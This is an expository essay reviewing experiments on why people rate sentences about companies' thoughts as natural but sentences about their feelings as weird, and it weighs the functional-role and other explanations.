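# Why People Deny Feelings to Groups: The Competing Explanations

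## What people say about the feelings of companies

People often talk about organisations as if they had minds. Readers see nothing odd in a business report that Microsoft intends to change its sales strategy, or that it believes Google is a serious competitor, but they would find it odd to read that Microsoft felt happy last Tuesday or was in pain. Philosophers and psychologists began running experiments on this difference in the 2000s, and they still disagree about its cause.

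Their disagreement concerns what people think about groups, which is a separate question from whether groups really feel anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that the United States may well be conscious. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues tentatively that groups are not conscious, drawing on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system's parts combine information into a whole. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle have the required kind of integration. Ordinary opinion does not settle this debate. Even if people are right that a company does not feel joy, their reasons could be bad, so the debate does not explain why they balk at the idea.

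### The terms

A phenomenal state, or feeling, is a mental state that there is something it is like to be in, such as pain. Fuller definitions tend to bring in a theory of consciousness, so Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, defines the notion by examples. His positive examples are sensory experiences, mental images, vivid emotions and dreams. His negative examples are the release of growth hormone and the knowledge and intentions that a person has but isn't currently thinking about. He defines phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the positive examples share and the negative examples lack.

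An intentional state is a mental state that is about something, as the belief that it will rain is about the weather. In this technical sense, intending to do something is only one of many intentional states. A mental state can be both intentional and phenomenal. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, a review of the field, lists pains and moods as states that some philosophers consider purely phenomenal, beliefs as states they consider purely intentional, and desires as both. Emotions are often both too. If a man regrets selling his house, his regret is about the sale, and he may also feel a pang.

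A group agent is an organised group that people describe as believing, wanting and deciding. List's examples are corporations, courts, non-governmental organisations and states. People waiting at a bus stop would not normally count as one.

An attribution is a person's judgment, true or false, that an entity has a given mental state, such as the judgment that a cat is jealous. Experimenters cannot observe attributions directly, so in much of this research they collect naturalness ratings. A participant reads a sentence such as "The cat is jealous" and scores how weird or natural it sounds, usually from 1 to 7. These ratings can mislead in both directions. A participant may give a low score because she thinks the sentence is false, but also because it is clumsy or seems to break off too early. A familiar figure of speech, such as "The company is bleeding money", can score high without anyone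 believing it literally.

### Knobe and Prinz's experiments

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz reported the finding that everyone in this debate tries to explain in *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008). They first looked at how people already talk by searching for phrases that pair a real company with a mental verb. According to Reuter, phrases like "Microsoft intends" and "Microsoft decides" were common, while phrases like "Microsoft feels happy" and "Microsoft feels pain" did not occur at all.

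That is suggestive, but a count of phrases shows only what people have had reason to write. Reporters have reason to cover a company's plans, but they might never mention its joy even if they thought it had some. So Knobe and Prinz also tested sentences that people would be unlikely to come across otherwise. They wrote ten about an invented company, Acme Corporation, five ascribing a phenomenal state to it and five a non-phenomenal one. Participants rated each sentence from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural").

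The table gives the mean ratings from the original study and from a repeat that two other philosophers, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery, ran with 51 people taking classes at the University of Pittsburgh.

| "Acme Corporation…" | Knobe and Prinz | Sytsma and Machery |
|---|---|---|
| is experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| is now experiencing great joy | 3.7 | 2.9 |
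| is getting depressed | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.9 |
| is feeling excruciating pain | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.6 |
| is now vividly imagining a purple square | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.6 |
| intends to release a new product this January | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| has just decided to adopt a new marketing plan | 5.2 to 6.6 | 6.2 |
| wants to change its corporate image | 5.2 to 6.6 | 6.1 |
| believes that its profit margin will soon increase | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.8 |
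| knows that it can never compete with GenCorp in the pharmaceuticals market | 5.2 to 6.6 | 5.6 |

The ranges are there because later accounts of the original study match the means to the sentences differently. Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, give "great joy" a mean of 4.7, whereas Reuter gives it 3.7. Reuter is probably right, because Knobe and Prinz said in a note how much the high score for the "sudden urge" had surprised them, and the urge also scored highest among the feeling sentences in Sytsma and Machery's own data.

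Whatever the exact pairing, the two sets of scores do not overlap. In the original study, the lowest-rated thought (5.2) scored higher than the highest-rated feeling (4.7). The five means in each set average about 6.2 for thoughts and 3.1 for feelings. In the Pittsburgh repeat the averages are 6.0 and 2.4, so if anything the gap was wider. Bryce Huebner and colleagues also repeated the result in 2010, as Reuter notes, and found significant differences between cultures. People in Hong Kong distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans did.

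People rated the urge to advertise differently from the other feelings. Knobe and Prinz ran a quick follow-up in which some people read that Acme was "experiencing" the urge and others that it was "feeling" it. The mean ratings were 2.9 for "experiencing" and 3.9 for "feeling", and they concluded that the original 4.7 might have been a fluke. Sytsma and Machery's mean of 4.0 for the "experiencing" version makes that a little harder to believe. It is also odd that the "feeling" version scored higher if talk of feeling puts people off. Advertising is something companies do, so an urge to advertise is connected to corporate business in a way that excruciating pain is not. The sentences in the feeling half of the list therefore differ from those in the other half in more than one way.

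All ten sentences are about Acme, which limits what they can establish. Participants did not rate "Jane is getting depressed" for comparison. Few people would doubt that this sentence sounds fine, but with the original design, readers have to assume the contrast with individuals.

### Upset, and feeling upset

The low scores for joy and depression do not show whether people think that a company cannot have emotions at all, or only that its emotions would not feel like anything. Knobe and Prinz illustrate the alternatives with the phrase "feeling upset". On one account, people take the phrase to mean being upset, and judge that no group can be upset. On the other, they take it to require both that the company be upset and that it be phenomenally conscious, and judge that the company fails only the second requirement.

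The accounts make different predictions about sentences without the word "feeling". If people think companies cannot be upset at all, "Acme is upset" should sound about as bad as "Acme is feeling upset". If people object only to treating companies as conscious, "Acme is upset" should sound acceptable. Knobe and Prinz, who favoured the second account, added two pairs of sentences to the original list and gave some participants the versions with "feeling" and others the versions without.

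The results looked decisive. "Acme Corp. regrets its recent decision" had a mean of 6.1, and "Acme Corp. is feeling regret" had 2.8. For "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" the mean was 5.3, against 1.9 for "Acme Corp. is feeling upset". The drop is more than three points on a seven-point scale in both pairs. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are perfectly willing to say that a group is upset or regrets something, and refuse only to say that it feels so. (The pairs have a flaw, which other experimenters soon noticed: the high-scoring sentences also mention what the emotion is about, and the low-scoring ones don't.)

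"Acme intends" may be only a loose way of describing some paperwork. If so, people deny companies a mind altogether, and the only puzzle is why some idioms have caught on and others haven't. *Finding the Mind in the Body* (Knobe, 2011) describes a brain-imaging study that Knobe ran with the psychologists Anna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe. People who read sentences of the "Acme intends" type showed activity in the regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds, particularly the right temporoparietal junction, which seems highly selective for thinking about beliefs and intentions. This makes the pure-idiom view less plausible, but it doesn't show whose mind the readers were thinking about. The same regions would presumably respond if they were picturing Acme's managers.

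### From ratings to physical make-up

Knobe and Prinz used these numbers to draw a conclusion about how people decide which things can feel, not just about how English is used. Most of the later explanations disagree with one step or another of their argument, so it helps to go through the steps in order.

1. People rate sentences about a company's thoughts as natural and sentences about its feelings as weird. If ratings are a fair guide to attribution, people attribute thoughts to companies and withhold feelings.
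2. The dividing line falls roughly where philosophers draw the line around phenomenal consciousness, and the comparison of "upset" with "feeling upset" suggests that the felt quality is what people withhold. So people with no philosophical training already have some concept of phenomenal consciousness.
3. There are two broad ways of sizing up a thing when one asks about its mind. One can look at its functional organisation, meaning what causes its states and what those states cause in turn, or at its physical make-up.
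4. A company could have states that do much the same work as feelings. Knobe and Prinz imagine a Microsoft that slows down and takes stock when cash runs low, and they count this as at least as close to depression as a corporate intention is to a human one.
5. Functional organisation therefore cannot be the obstacle, or it would be an obstacle to intentions as well. That leaves physical make-up. People's attributions of feelings depend partly on what a thing consists of, and their attributions of beliefs and intentions do not depend on it in the same way.

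The conclusion goes against a traditional view that people attribute mental states only to explain and predict behaviour, somewhat as physicists posit unseen particles. On that view, it should make no difference whether the thing behaving is a living body or an organisation.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which has the least evidence. Knobe and Prinz argue that a company could be organised in the way they describe, but the inference requires that participants who read one bare sentence about Acme actually supposed it had a state that works like joy or depression. Sytsma and Machery point out that nobody had tested this. The fifth step is an elimination, so it is only as reliable as its list of candidates. Knobe later conceded this in *Finding the Mind in the Body*, writing that corporations differ from human beings in numerous respects and that any of those differences could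 be producing the effect.

"Physical make-up" also covers two different ideas. One is that people deny feelings to a company because it has no body, or not the right type of body. Knobe put forward this hypothesis for a general audience in Scientific American's *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?* at the end of 2008, and returned to it in 2011. The other, narrower idea is that people deny feelings to anything made up of other agents. Knobe and Prinz leaned towards this one in their original paper, after participants were willing to say that an enchanted chair could feel happy or sad. Both ideas rule out feelings for a company, so ratings of Acme alone cannot distinguish between them.

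### Four explanations

Knobe remarked in Scientific American that no one had yet proposed a unified theory of the whole pattern. Four explanations have since dominated the discussion. According to the functional-role explanation, people deny feelings to groups because they think groups have no states that do what feelings do, above all in guiding action. According to the embodiment explanation, they do so because groups lack a body, or a body of the right kind. According to the AGENCY model, eyes, distinctive motion and interactive behaviour are cues that make us class a thing as an agent and so dispose us to attribute feelings to it, and companies show few of these cues. According to the composition explanation, people deny feelings to groups because groups are made of members who have minds of their own.

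Each explanation has to account for two gaps, one between groups and individuals and one between thoughts and feelings. "Is getting depressed" sounds strange about Acme but ordinary about Jane, and the same participants who reject Acme's depression accept its plans and beliefs. If people simply held that companies have no minds, that would explain the low scores for joy but not the 6.3 for "intends". If feelings were harder to attribute than thoughts across the board, Jane's depression should sound strange too. Explanations that appeal to a company's lack of a body, or to its members having minds of their own, are incomplete unless they also show why these facts apparently rule out a company's pain but not its beliefs. A good explanation would also account for why an urge to advertise scores near the middle of the scale while excruciating pain scores close to the bottom.

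## Whether the reluctance is really about feelings

Knobe and Prinz meant their paired sentences to isolate the word "feeling", but they changed two things. When they added "feeling" to the sentence about regret, they also took out the decision, so a reader of the low-scoring version never learns what Acme regrets. They removed the court's ruling from the other pair in the same way. Either change, or both, could have lowered the scores.

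### Moving the court's ruling

Sytsma and Machery checked this by moving the extra phrase to the other sentence in each pair. One pair described Acme as "feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" or just "upset". The other described it as "feeling regret about its recent decision" or said only that it "regrets", with no object. The same 51 people who had taken part in the repeat of the ten-sentence experiment rated these sentences. Some saw the two with "feeling" and the rest saw the two without.

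Sentences containing "feeling" scored higher than those without it, whereas they should have scored lower if the word put people off. "Feeling regret about its recent decision" had a mean of 3.9, compared with 3.2 for "regrets", and "feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" had a mean of 3.9, compared with 3.0 for "upset".

Sytsma and Machery describe this as a reversal of the original result, which is a little strong. A p value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant only when that probability is below .05. Here it was .15 for regret and .059 for upset. So the study gives good reason to doubt that "feeling" alone caused Knobe and Prinz's three-point drop, but only weak reason to think that people prefer the sentences with "feeling".

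It also can't show that "feeling" makes no difference, because the new pairs still differ in two ways, just the other way round. Between them, though, the two studies cover all four combinations:

| Is "feeling" in the sentence? | Is the object of the emotion in the sentence? | Regret | Upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| No | No | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Yes | No | 2.8 | 1.9 |

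The top and bottom rows are Knobe and Prinz's figures, and the middle rows are Sytsma and Machery's. Taken at face value, leaving out the object lowers the score by 1.1 to 2.9 points and adding "feeling" lowers it by 0.4 to 2.2, so both changes matter. Comparing scores across different groups of raters is risky, and "Acme Corporation regrets" probably scored lower because of its grammar. Still, the table is a reason not to dismiss the effect of the word "feeling" based on the second study alone.

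### McDonald's and Donald

The philosopher Adam Arico ran a cleaner test in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010), varying the two things independently within one experiment. He also argued that finding out whether people treat the feelings of groups specially requires comparing a group's feeling both with a state of the same group that isn't a feeling and with the same feeling in an individual, which Knobe and Prinz had left out.

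Arico wrote sentences about twelve groups and twelve individuals, each in four versions. For example, McDonald's "is upset" or "is feeling upset", with or without the words "about the court's recent ruling", and the matching sentences are about a man called Donald. In another pair, the Giants, an American football team, "felt proud after they won the Super Bowl", and so did a man called Manning. Judging by the degrees of freedom in his statistics, 29 people rated the groups and 32 rated the individuals.

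The word "feeling" made no significant difference to the ratings of sentences about groups (p = .53). These sentences sounded better when they included context (a court ruling or a Super Bowl win), with or without "feeling" (p < .0001). Context had no detectable effect for individuals (p = .89), presumably because "Donald is upset" already sounds fine and has little room to improve. People still rated groups lower than individuals, but mainly when the sentence gave no context.

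On these results, people are no more reluctant to say that McDonald's feels upset than that it is upset. They dislike hearing that a group is upset, or feels upset, when no reason is given. This finding would be strong evidence against Knobe and Prinz if the versions without the word "feeling" didn't describe a feeling, but it isn't clear that they didn't. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested to Arico that people may rate "is upset" and "is feeling upset" alike because both describe a feeling. This objection is hardest to answer for the battalion in Arico's list. He counts "The battalion is feeling excruciating pain" as ascribing a phenomenal state, but not "The battalion is in excruciating pain", yet it is hard to see what excruciating pain would be if nobody felt it.

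Context could also have changed what people took the words to mean. Arico considers whether readers use "feeling proud" more loosely when a team has just won the Super Bowl, and so accept the sentence without thinking that the team itself experiences anything. He prefers another explanation but grants that his data fit this one.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about the null result. With 29 raters, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of "feeling". And only about a third of Arico's groups were businesses. The others included a sorority, a battalion and a board of trustees, which are easier to picture as a set of people than Acme is. So his result doesn't quite contradict the cross-study comparison, in which "feeling" seemed to lower a company's rating by a point or two.

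### The original list, with context in mind

*Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) concludes from this line of work that the difference between the two kinds of state vanished once experimenters corrected the design. That fairly describes the results for "upset" and "feeling upset", but not for the longer list about Acme. The 51 people who rated the reworded sentences about regret also rated that list, and they still put Acme's plans and beliefs far above its feelings.

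But the longer list also has a problem with context. All five sentences about thoughts mention company business, such as a profit margin or a new product. Only one of the five about feelings does, the "sudden urge to pursue internet advertising". The sentences about joy, depression and pain give no object or cause, and Acme, a pharmaceuticals firm, would have little reason to imagine a purple square.

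Sytsma and Machery's figures allow a rough correction. Three of their sentences combine "feeling" or "experiencing" with something a company might care about: the urge to advertise, regret about a decision, and upset about a court ruling. Their means are 4.0, 3.9 and 3.9, about 2.1 points below the average of 6.0 for thoughts. The gap for the original five feeling sentences was about 3.6 points, so context might account for a bit over a third of it. This estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because it rests on three sentences that nobody designed for the purpose. Still, it suggests that what the sentences were about explains a good part of the gap, though a substantial part remains.

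### Who is supposed to be upset

All these experiments rely on people thinking about McDonald's when they rate a sentence about McDonald's. People might instead take the sentence as a figure of speech. In *Genuinely collective emotions*, Huebner cites unpublished evidence against this from Arico and colleagues. Participants sorted sentences into figurative ones, like "Einstein was an egghead", and literal ones, like "Carpenters build houses", and they tended to classify sentences such as "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literal.

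A sentence can be literally true of a group without being about the group as a single thing. "The jury is tired" just means that the jurors are tired. Philosophers call this a distributive reading, one that applies the state to each of the members. "The jury has twelve members" can't be read this way, since no juror has twelve members. "The company is upset" could be read either way. Jenkins et al. (2014) note that people's judgments about groups are sometimes judgments about one or more members, as when someone who wonders whether a country is hiding nuclear weapons is mostly wondering about its leader. At other times, people seem to treat the group as an entity in itself.

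In *Thinking things and feeling things*, Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013) tested whether people read sentences about a group's mental states as being about its members or about the organisation itself. Participants replaced the group's name with a pronoun. Those thinking of the members should tend to write "they", and those thinking of the organisation should tend to write "it". The researchers concluded that people generally read such sentences distributively, as being about various members.

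This matters more than the dispute over wording because it affects what the ratings are evidence for. Suppose a participant reads "Acme is upset about the court's recent ruling", takes it to mean that people at Acme are upset, and gives it a 6. Her rating tests none of the four explanations, because the people at Acme have bodies and faces, have states that do everything being upset normally does, and aren't made of other people.

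The distributive reading would also explain Arico's context effect, though this is an inference from his results that he did not test. Readers can easily accept that one man is upset without hearing why. They find it odder that everyone at McDonald's is upset, and want to know what could have upset them all. Context such as a court ruling, a lost game or an attack on a battalion gives the members of a group a shared reason to be upset.

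The pronoun test is imperfect, though. English speakers often call a company "they" without thinking of anyone in particular, as in "I complained to my bank and they ignored me", so a plural pronoun doesn't prove that someone is thinking of the members. People may also choose a distributive reading because they already think the group itself can't be upset. A charitable listener who finds "Acme is upset" absurd looks for a sensible meaning, such as "the people at Acme are upset". In that case, the reluctance would explain the plural pronouns, so they wouldn't be a reason to doubt that it exists.

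People also don't always think of the members when they judge a group. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, told participants about a company board that adopted a profitable programme which harmed the environment. In the story, every member had personally opposed the programme and tried to stop it. About 76% of participants still said that the board had harmed the environment intentionally. In a larger version with 411 people, the board had three named members, and its decision procedure left no room for their personal views. Participants rated the intentions of both the board and its members on a scale from 0 to 8. When the members opposed the programme instead of supporting it, ratings of their own intentions fell from 6.0 to 5.1, while ratings of the board's intentions fell only from 6.0 to 5.6. Participants evidently didn't judge the board just by adding up their judgments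 of its members.

These experiments covered intentions and blame, so they don't refute Phelan and colleagues about feelings, which matter most here. People may think of the organisation when they read that Acme intends something and of its staff when they read that Acme is upset. That alone would produce a version of the original asymmetry, but we would still need to explain why readers take "Acme" to mean different things in the two cases. According to Huebner, Knobe remarked on how hard it is to keep the group itself in mind, saying that the idea of collective happiness made him picture the Boston Red Sox arranging themselves in the shape of a smile.

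The description of a group also matters. *The paradox of group mind* compares calling the same people "a group" with calling them "a collection of people". The wording changed how much mind participants saw in them, which in turn changed how much sympathy participants had for them. Experimenters who want judgments about the organisation itself therefore have to make that clear, for instance by stating that no employee is upset and then asking whether the company is.

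### Body, heart and mind

So far "feelings" has covered pain, joy, regret and the imagining of purple squares, because philosophers classify all of these as phenomenal states. Ordinary people may not classify mental states that way. Wyrwa objects that experimenters have usually tested one or two types of phenomenal state and drawn conclusions about all of them. He argues that to show that people respond to felt quality as such, experimenters would have to find that people treat every type alike.

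In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman (2017) asked people how capable various beings, such as a beetle or a robot, were of each item on a long list of mental capacities. They then used statistics to find which capacities people tended to grant or deny together. The capacities fell into three clusters, which the psychologists called body, heart and mind. "Body" contained physical sensations and needs such as pain and hunger. "Heart" contained social and moral emotions such as pride, guilt and embarrassment. "Mind" contained remembering and making choices, but also seeing, which philosophers treat as a standard example of a phenomenal state.

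If people apply the same divisions to companies, "do groups have feelings?" combines at least two questions that could have different answers. People might think that a company can't feel hunger or pain but could plausibly feel regret. Weisman and her colleagues didn't ask about companies, so this idea needs evidence from elsewhere.

Some of the Acme scores fit this explanation. In Sytsma and Machery's sample, "is feeling excruciating pain" scored 1.6 and "is feeling regret about its recent decision" scored 3.9. Both sentences use the word "feeling", so that word can't be the cause of the difference. But the regret sentence includes an object, which the pain sentence doesn't, and it has no word as strong as "excruciating". With its object removed, "is upset" scored 3.0, still well above pain, though that version also dropped the word "feeling". Other scores fit less well. Depression scored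 only 1.9, though it is at least partly an emotion. Imagining a purple square also scored 1.6, though it involves no bodily sensation or need.

Pain is also an awkward test case because many people may not think of it as a feeling. Most philosophers hold that a pain must be felt to exist, but many other people disagree. Reuter describes an experiment he ran with Sytsma about soldiers who are badly injured in battle and notice nothing until the fighting is over. About 70% of participants said that such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. Reuter and Sytsma infer that most people probably think of pain as something located in a part of the body, like a wound. Others reply that people use the word "pain" differently in different contexts, or that it has more than one meaning. But if Reuter and Sytsma are even partly right, "Acme is in pain" may sound weird because Acme has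 no body part for the pain to be in. The low score would then be weak evidence about whether people think Acme could be conscious.

A fairer comparison would give both states a cause and keep everything else the same. It could compare "Acme is in pain after the failed merger" with "Acme is ashamed after the failed merger", and use the same two sentences about Jane. Arico's list comes close, since it includes a battalion in pain "from the attack" and a sorority with regrets "about the recent decision". But readers can easily take a battalion in pain to mean many soldiers in pain. On present evidence, people probably deny groups bodily feelings more firmly than social emotions, but nobody should rely on that until someone has asked about the company and its staff separately.

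### What is left to explain

Two differences remain after the corrections. First, when a sentence gives no cause or object for a mental state, people find it less natural about a group than about an individual, whether or not it includes the word "feeling". Second, people find it far more natural to say that a company plans, wants or believes something about its business than to say that it is in pain, depressed or picturing a purple square. The second difference is smaller for emotions that fit the company's affairs. People rate sentences about a company's regret over a decision near the middle of the scale with the word "feeling" and near the top without it, though this comparison is across studies.

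The evidence does not establish that people distinguish being upset from feeling upset, or that they deny groups every state philosophers call phenomenal. A high rating for "the company is upset" also does not establish that people attribute the upset to the company rather than to its staff. An explanation of the reluctance should therefore explain why groups get low scores for pain and depression but high scores for plans and beliefs. Explaining why "feeling upset" sounds worse than "upset" should not count in its favor, since that difference may have nothing to do with groups.

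## Doing the work of a feeling: the functional-role explanation

According to the functional-role explanation, a mental state plays a certain role in whatever has it, and this is roughly why people accept that a company like Acme can have plans but resist the idea that it can be depressed. They can see that something in Acme plays the role of a plan, because it can file a lawsuit and build a factory, but they doubt that anything in it plays the role of depression, because it can't cry or lose sleep.

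### What fear does

The functional role of a mental state is what typically causes it and what it typically causes, including other mental states and behaviour. Suppose a woman out walking sees a bear. The sight causes fear, as a growl or a fresh paw print might have done. Her fear makes her stop thinking about lunch, believe that she is in danger and want to get away. It also makes her heart pound and leads her to freeze, back off or run, depending on what else she believes. If she has read that bears chase people who run, the same fear may keep her standing still.

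The role of a mental state includes its links to other mental states as well as to stimuli and responses, because a mental state leads to a particular action only in combination with others. Logical behaviourists tried to define mental states as tendencies to behave, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) points out that a person with a strong enough motive can hide excruciating pain, and a skilled actor can produce all the behaviour of pain while feeling none.

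That looks circular, because it defines one mental state by mentioning several more. In 1972 the philosopher David Lewis presented a way round the problem, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. One writes down the commonplaces about fear and the states around it, replaces the name of each mental state with a letter, and says that there are states that fit the pattern. A much simplified version for fear would read:

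> There are states x, y and z such that signs of danger tend to cause x, x tends to cause y and z, and the three together tend to cause fleeing, hiding or freezing.

Here x is fear, y is the belief that one is in danger and z is the desire to get away, but the sentence uses none of those words. It doesn't mention nerves or flesh either, so a Martian could satisfy it, and so in principle could a company. But it does mention behaviour, and whether a company satisfies it depends on which behaviour is listed, since a company can flee a risky market but can't tremble.

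Functionalist philosophers think that being in a mental state is just having something that plays the right role. The functional-role explanation concerns only how ordinary people decide which mental states to attribute, so it could be right even if functionalism is false.

### From roles to companies

The idea that people attribute feelings based on what feelings do can mean two things. The role claim is that people attribute fear only to things they think have a state that plays fear's role. The need claim is that people attribute fear only where it is needed to guide or explain what the thing does.

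The role claim and the need claim can lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose Acme withdraws a product after its lawyers circulate a report predicting a ruinous lawsuit. An observer might grant that some state of alarm spread through the company and changed what every department did, much as fear changes what a person does. She might still see no need to mention fear, because the report and the managers' decision already explain the withdrawal. She could then call Acme afraid under the role claim but not under the need claim.

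The need claim is too strong as a rule about individuals. People still think a paralysed man is in pain even if he can't act on it, and someone who says that Jane is imagining a purple square is rarely trying to explain what Jane does next. A weaker version, that a feeling sounds more natural when it would explain something, fits some of the Acme scores. An urge to advertise would explain an advertising campaign, whereas excruciating pain wouldn't explain anything that companies ordinarily do. But the urge also had the advantage of being about company business, so its higher score can't show that explanatory usefulness matters.

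The role claim gives the clearer argument:

1. People attribute a feeling to a thing only if they think it has a state with that feeling's role.
2. People think that groups have no states with the roles of joy, pain, depression and so on.
3. Therefore people do not attribute these feelings to groups.

The argument explains why people treat thoughts differently from feelings only if people also think groups have states that play the roles of beliefs and intentions. That seems a safe assumption, because an intention to release a product in January typically leads to budgeting, hiring and the release itself, all of which a company can do.

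The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. But the premise about roles is only that a role is necessary for people to attribute feelings. People might also require a body. A company would then meet neither requirement, and the functional-role and embodiment explanations would both be partly right. To show that the missing role fully explains the denial, a defender also needs evidence that people will attribute feelings to anything they think has the role, whatever it is made of.

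### Microsoft runs short of cash

Knobe and Prinz used the example of a depressed Microsoft to attack the premise about groups. In their example, a department that monitors cash flow warns all the others when cash runs too low, and they stop work on their projects and reflect on what they might have been doing wrong. This fits the general pattern of depression, in which something goes badly, activity drops, and attention turns to past mistakes.

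Sytsma and Machery objected that nobody had tested whether readers think of Acme this way, and they doubted that companies are at all likely to work like this. The second objection seems overstated, since firms that run short of cash often freeze projects and rethink their strategy. But most people would call this cost-cutting, and the words "Acme is getting depressed" seem very unlikely to bring it to mind.

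Sytsma and Machery's main reply is that a role can be described more or less abstractly. In the abstract, depression is a drop in activity that follows a setback and leaves time to reconsider, but a more concrete description also includes particular behaviour and changes in the body. To find out what ordinary people associate with depression, they searched the web for "recognizing depression" and used the first site listed. They avoided the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual because they wanted the lay picture. The symptoms on the site included insomnia or oversleeping, changes in appetite and weight, thoughts of self-injury, restlessness, and headaches that don't respond to treatment. Microsoft can't have any of these, however its departments are organised. Joy raises the same problem, because a company can't smile, laugh or wag its tail.

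If people have concrete roles in mind, the functional-role explanation can account for more than the broad gap between thoughts and feelings. An intention has few bodily signs, so a company's lack of a body matters little. Regret has some, but it also leads to apologies and reversed decisions, which companies can make. Pain leads to wincing and crying out, which require a body. Regret should therefore score between plans and pain, and it did, though the wording of the regret sentence may have helped. The purple square is harder to explain, because imagining one has hardly any typical effect on behaviour even in humans, so it isn't obvious what a company would fail to do.

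There is also evidence that people don't use a concrete role as a strict checklist. Reuter describes a study by Díaz (2022) in which participants read stories and rated how far an emotion was present. The stories differed in whether the character evaluated the situation in the relevant way (as a loss, say, for sadness), underwent bodily changes, and was inclined to act accordingly. None of the three was necessary or sufficient. If people judge companies in the same way, the lack of tears and headaches should count against Acme being depressed without ruling it out. A company that evaluated its situation as a loss and acted on that evaluation might get a middling rating.

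### Burritos and lawsuits

In their first study, Sytsma and Machery tested whether sentences about behaviour would produce a gap like the one between Acme's thoughts and its feelings. They had 22 people use the usual seven-point scale to rate ten sentences about what Acme was doing or what had happened to it. They expected five of the sentences to suit only an individual and the other five to suit a company.

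| Suited to an individual | Mean | Suited to a company | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| was murdered during a mugging attempt yesterday | 1.2 | is suing GenCorp | 6.2 |
| is eating a burrito with hot sauce | 1.2 | is funding a research project on solar powered automobiles | 6.2 |
| is now napping on the sleeper-sofa | 1.6 | just hired a new head of marketing | 6.6 |
| is walking the dog | 1.7 | has just renovated its corporate headquarters | 6.6 |
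| has insomnia | 2.0 | is building a new factory | 6.7 |

The two sets average about 1.5 and 6.5, so a gap like the one between Acme's feelings and its thoughts (2.4 against 6.0), or even a somewhat larger one, can appear when no feeling is involved. Sytsma and Machery note that "has insomnia" (2.0) scored almost the same as "is getting depressed" (1.9).

Everyone already knew that companies don't eat burritos. The study is useful because it shows that low ratings for Acme's feelings are what we would see if people cared only about what Acme can do. It doesn't show that people do care only about this, because the two sets of sentences could score equally low for different reasons, and different participants rated the burrito and the depression.

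The study also fits a rival explanation equally well. All five of the individual activities require a body, so someone who thinks that companies lack feelings because they lack bodies would expect the same scores. More generally, the more concrete the role of a feeling is, the harder it becomes to separate the functional-role explanation from the embodiment explanation. If smiling is part of joy's role, nothing without a face can fill the role completely. The two explanations still disagree about why the face matters. On the functional-role explanation it matters only for what it lets its owner do, so something that managed to do the same without a body should get the same attributions. (Phelan and his colleague Wesley Buckwalter tried this with a ghost, and people credited it with happiness and anger as readily as a living man.)

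### A stockbroker defines depression

Sytsma and Machery's third study comes closest to testing whether people would grant a company a feeling if they knew it had a state with the right role. They turned Knobe and Prinz's example into a story about a stockbroker called John. He tells investors that depression is a decrease in activity in response to a bad situation, giving time to reflect on possible mistakes and change plans. He says that Acme is in such a state, and describes how its cash-flow department warned the other departments, which stopped to reconsider. He then advises investors to wait before buying the stock. Some of the 48 participants read that his reason was that "Acme Corporation is depressed", and the rest read that it "is feeling depressed".

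The mean ratings were 4.1 for "is depressed" and 4.0 for "is feeling depressed", and the difference was far from significant (p = .85). The researchers calculated that the study had about a three in four chance of detecting a large effect of the word "feeling", so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

With the role spelled out, the rating is about two points higher than the 1.9 that "is getting depressed" scored in the original list. This tentatively supports the functional-role explanation, because the story only adds an account of what the company's state does. It gives Acme no body or face, and its members are still people. If people refused to attribute depression to Acme purely because of what a company is made of, the story shouldn't have raised the rating.

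But this comparison is weak. Different people gave the two ratings, and they rated differently worded sentences in different circumstances. In the first study, "is getting depressed" appeared in a list beside sentences about profit margins and new products, which would make almost anything about depression sound odd. In the third, it came at the end of a story that had prepared the reader for it, and John had just defined the word. A participant could find his conclusion natural, given his definition, without thinking that Acme was depressed in the ordinary sense. People also routinely call markets and share prices depressed, so a speech to investors may be the setting where the word is least likely to suggest a feeling. A proper test would leave out the definition and randomly assign people to read the same speech with or without the description of what Acme's departments did.

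Sytsma and Machery themselves stressed how low the scores were. They had expected people to accept "is depressed" once they knew the abstract role, but the mean was no different from the midpoint of the scale. The standard deviation was 1.5, which is too small for an even split between people who found the sentence completely natural and people who found it completely weird. The researchers suspected that participants saw John's definition as technical and varied in how willing they were to go along with it. On this reading, people ordinarily have something more concrete in mind, and a company that fills the abstract role only partly qualifies as depressed.

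The ratings are compatible with that reading, but also with the view that people require both a role and something else. The study does count against Knobe and Prinz's assumption that readers already took Acme to have the full functional role of depression. If readers had, describing the role should not have changed their ratings.

### A robot that sees red

Companies differ from people in so many ways that Sytsma and Machery recommended a different comparison for studying feelings. They chose a simple robot, an individual that behaves exactly like a person in some situation but that philosophers, at least, would hesitate to call conscious. The robot has a body, though not a living one, and isn't made of other people, so researchers can use it to test the premise about roles without the complications of groups.

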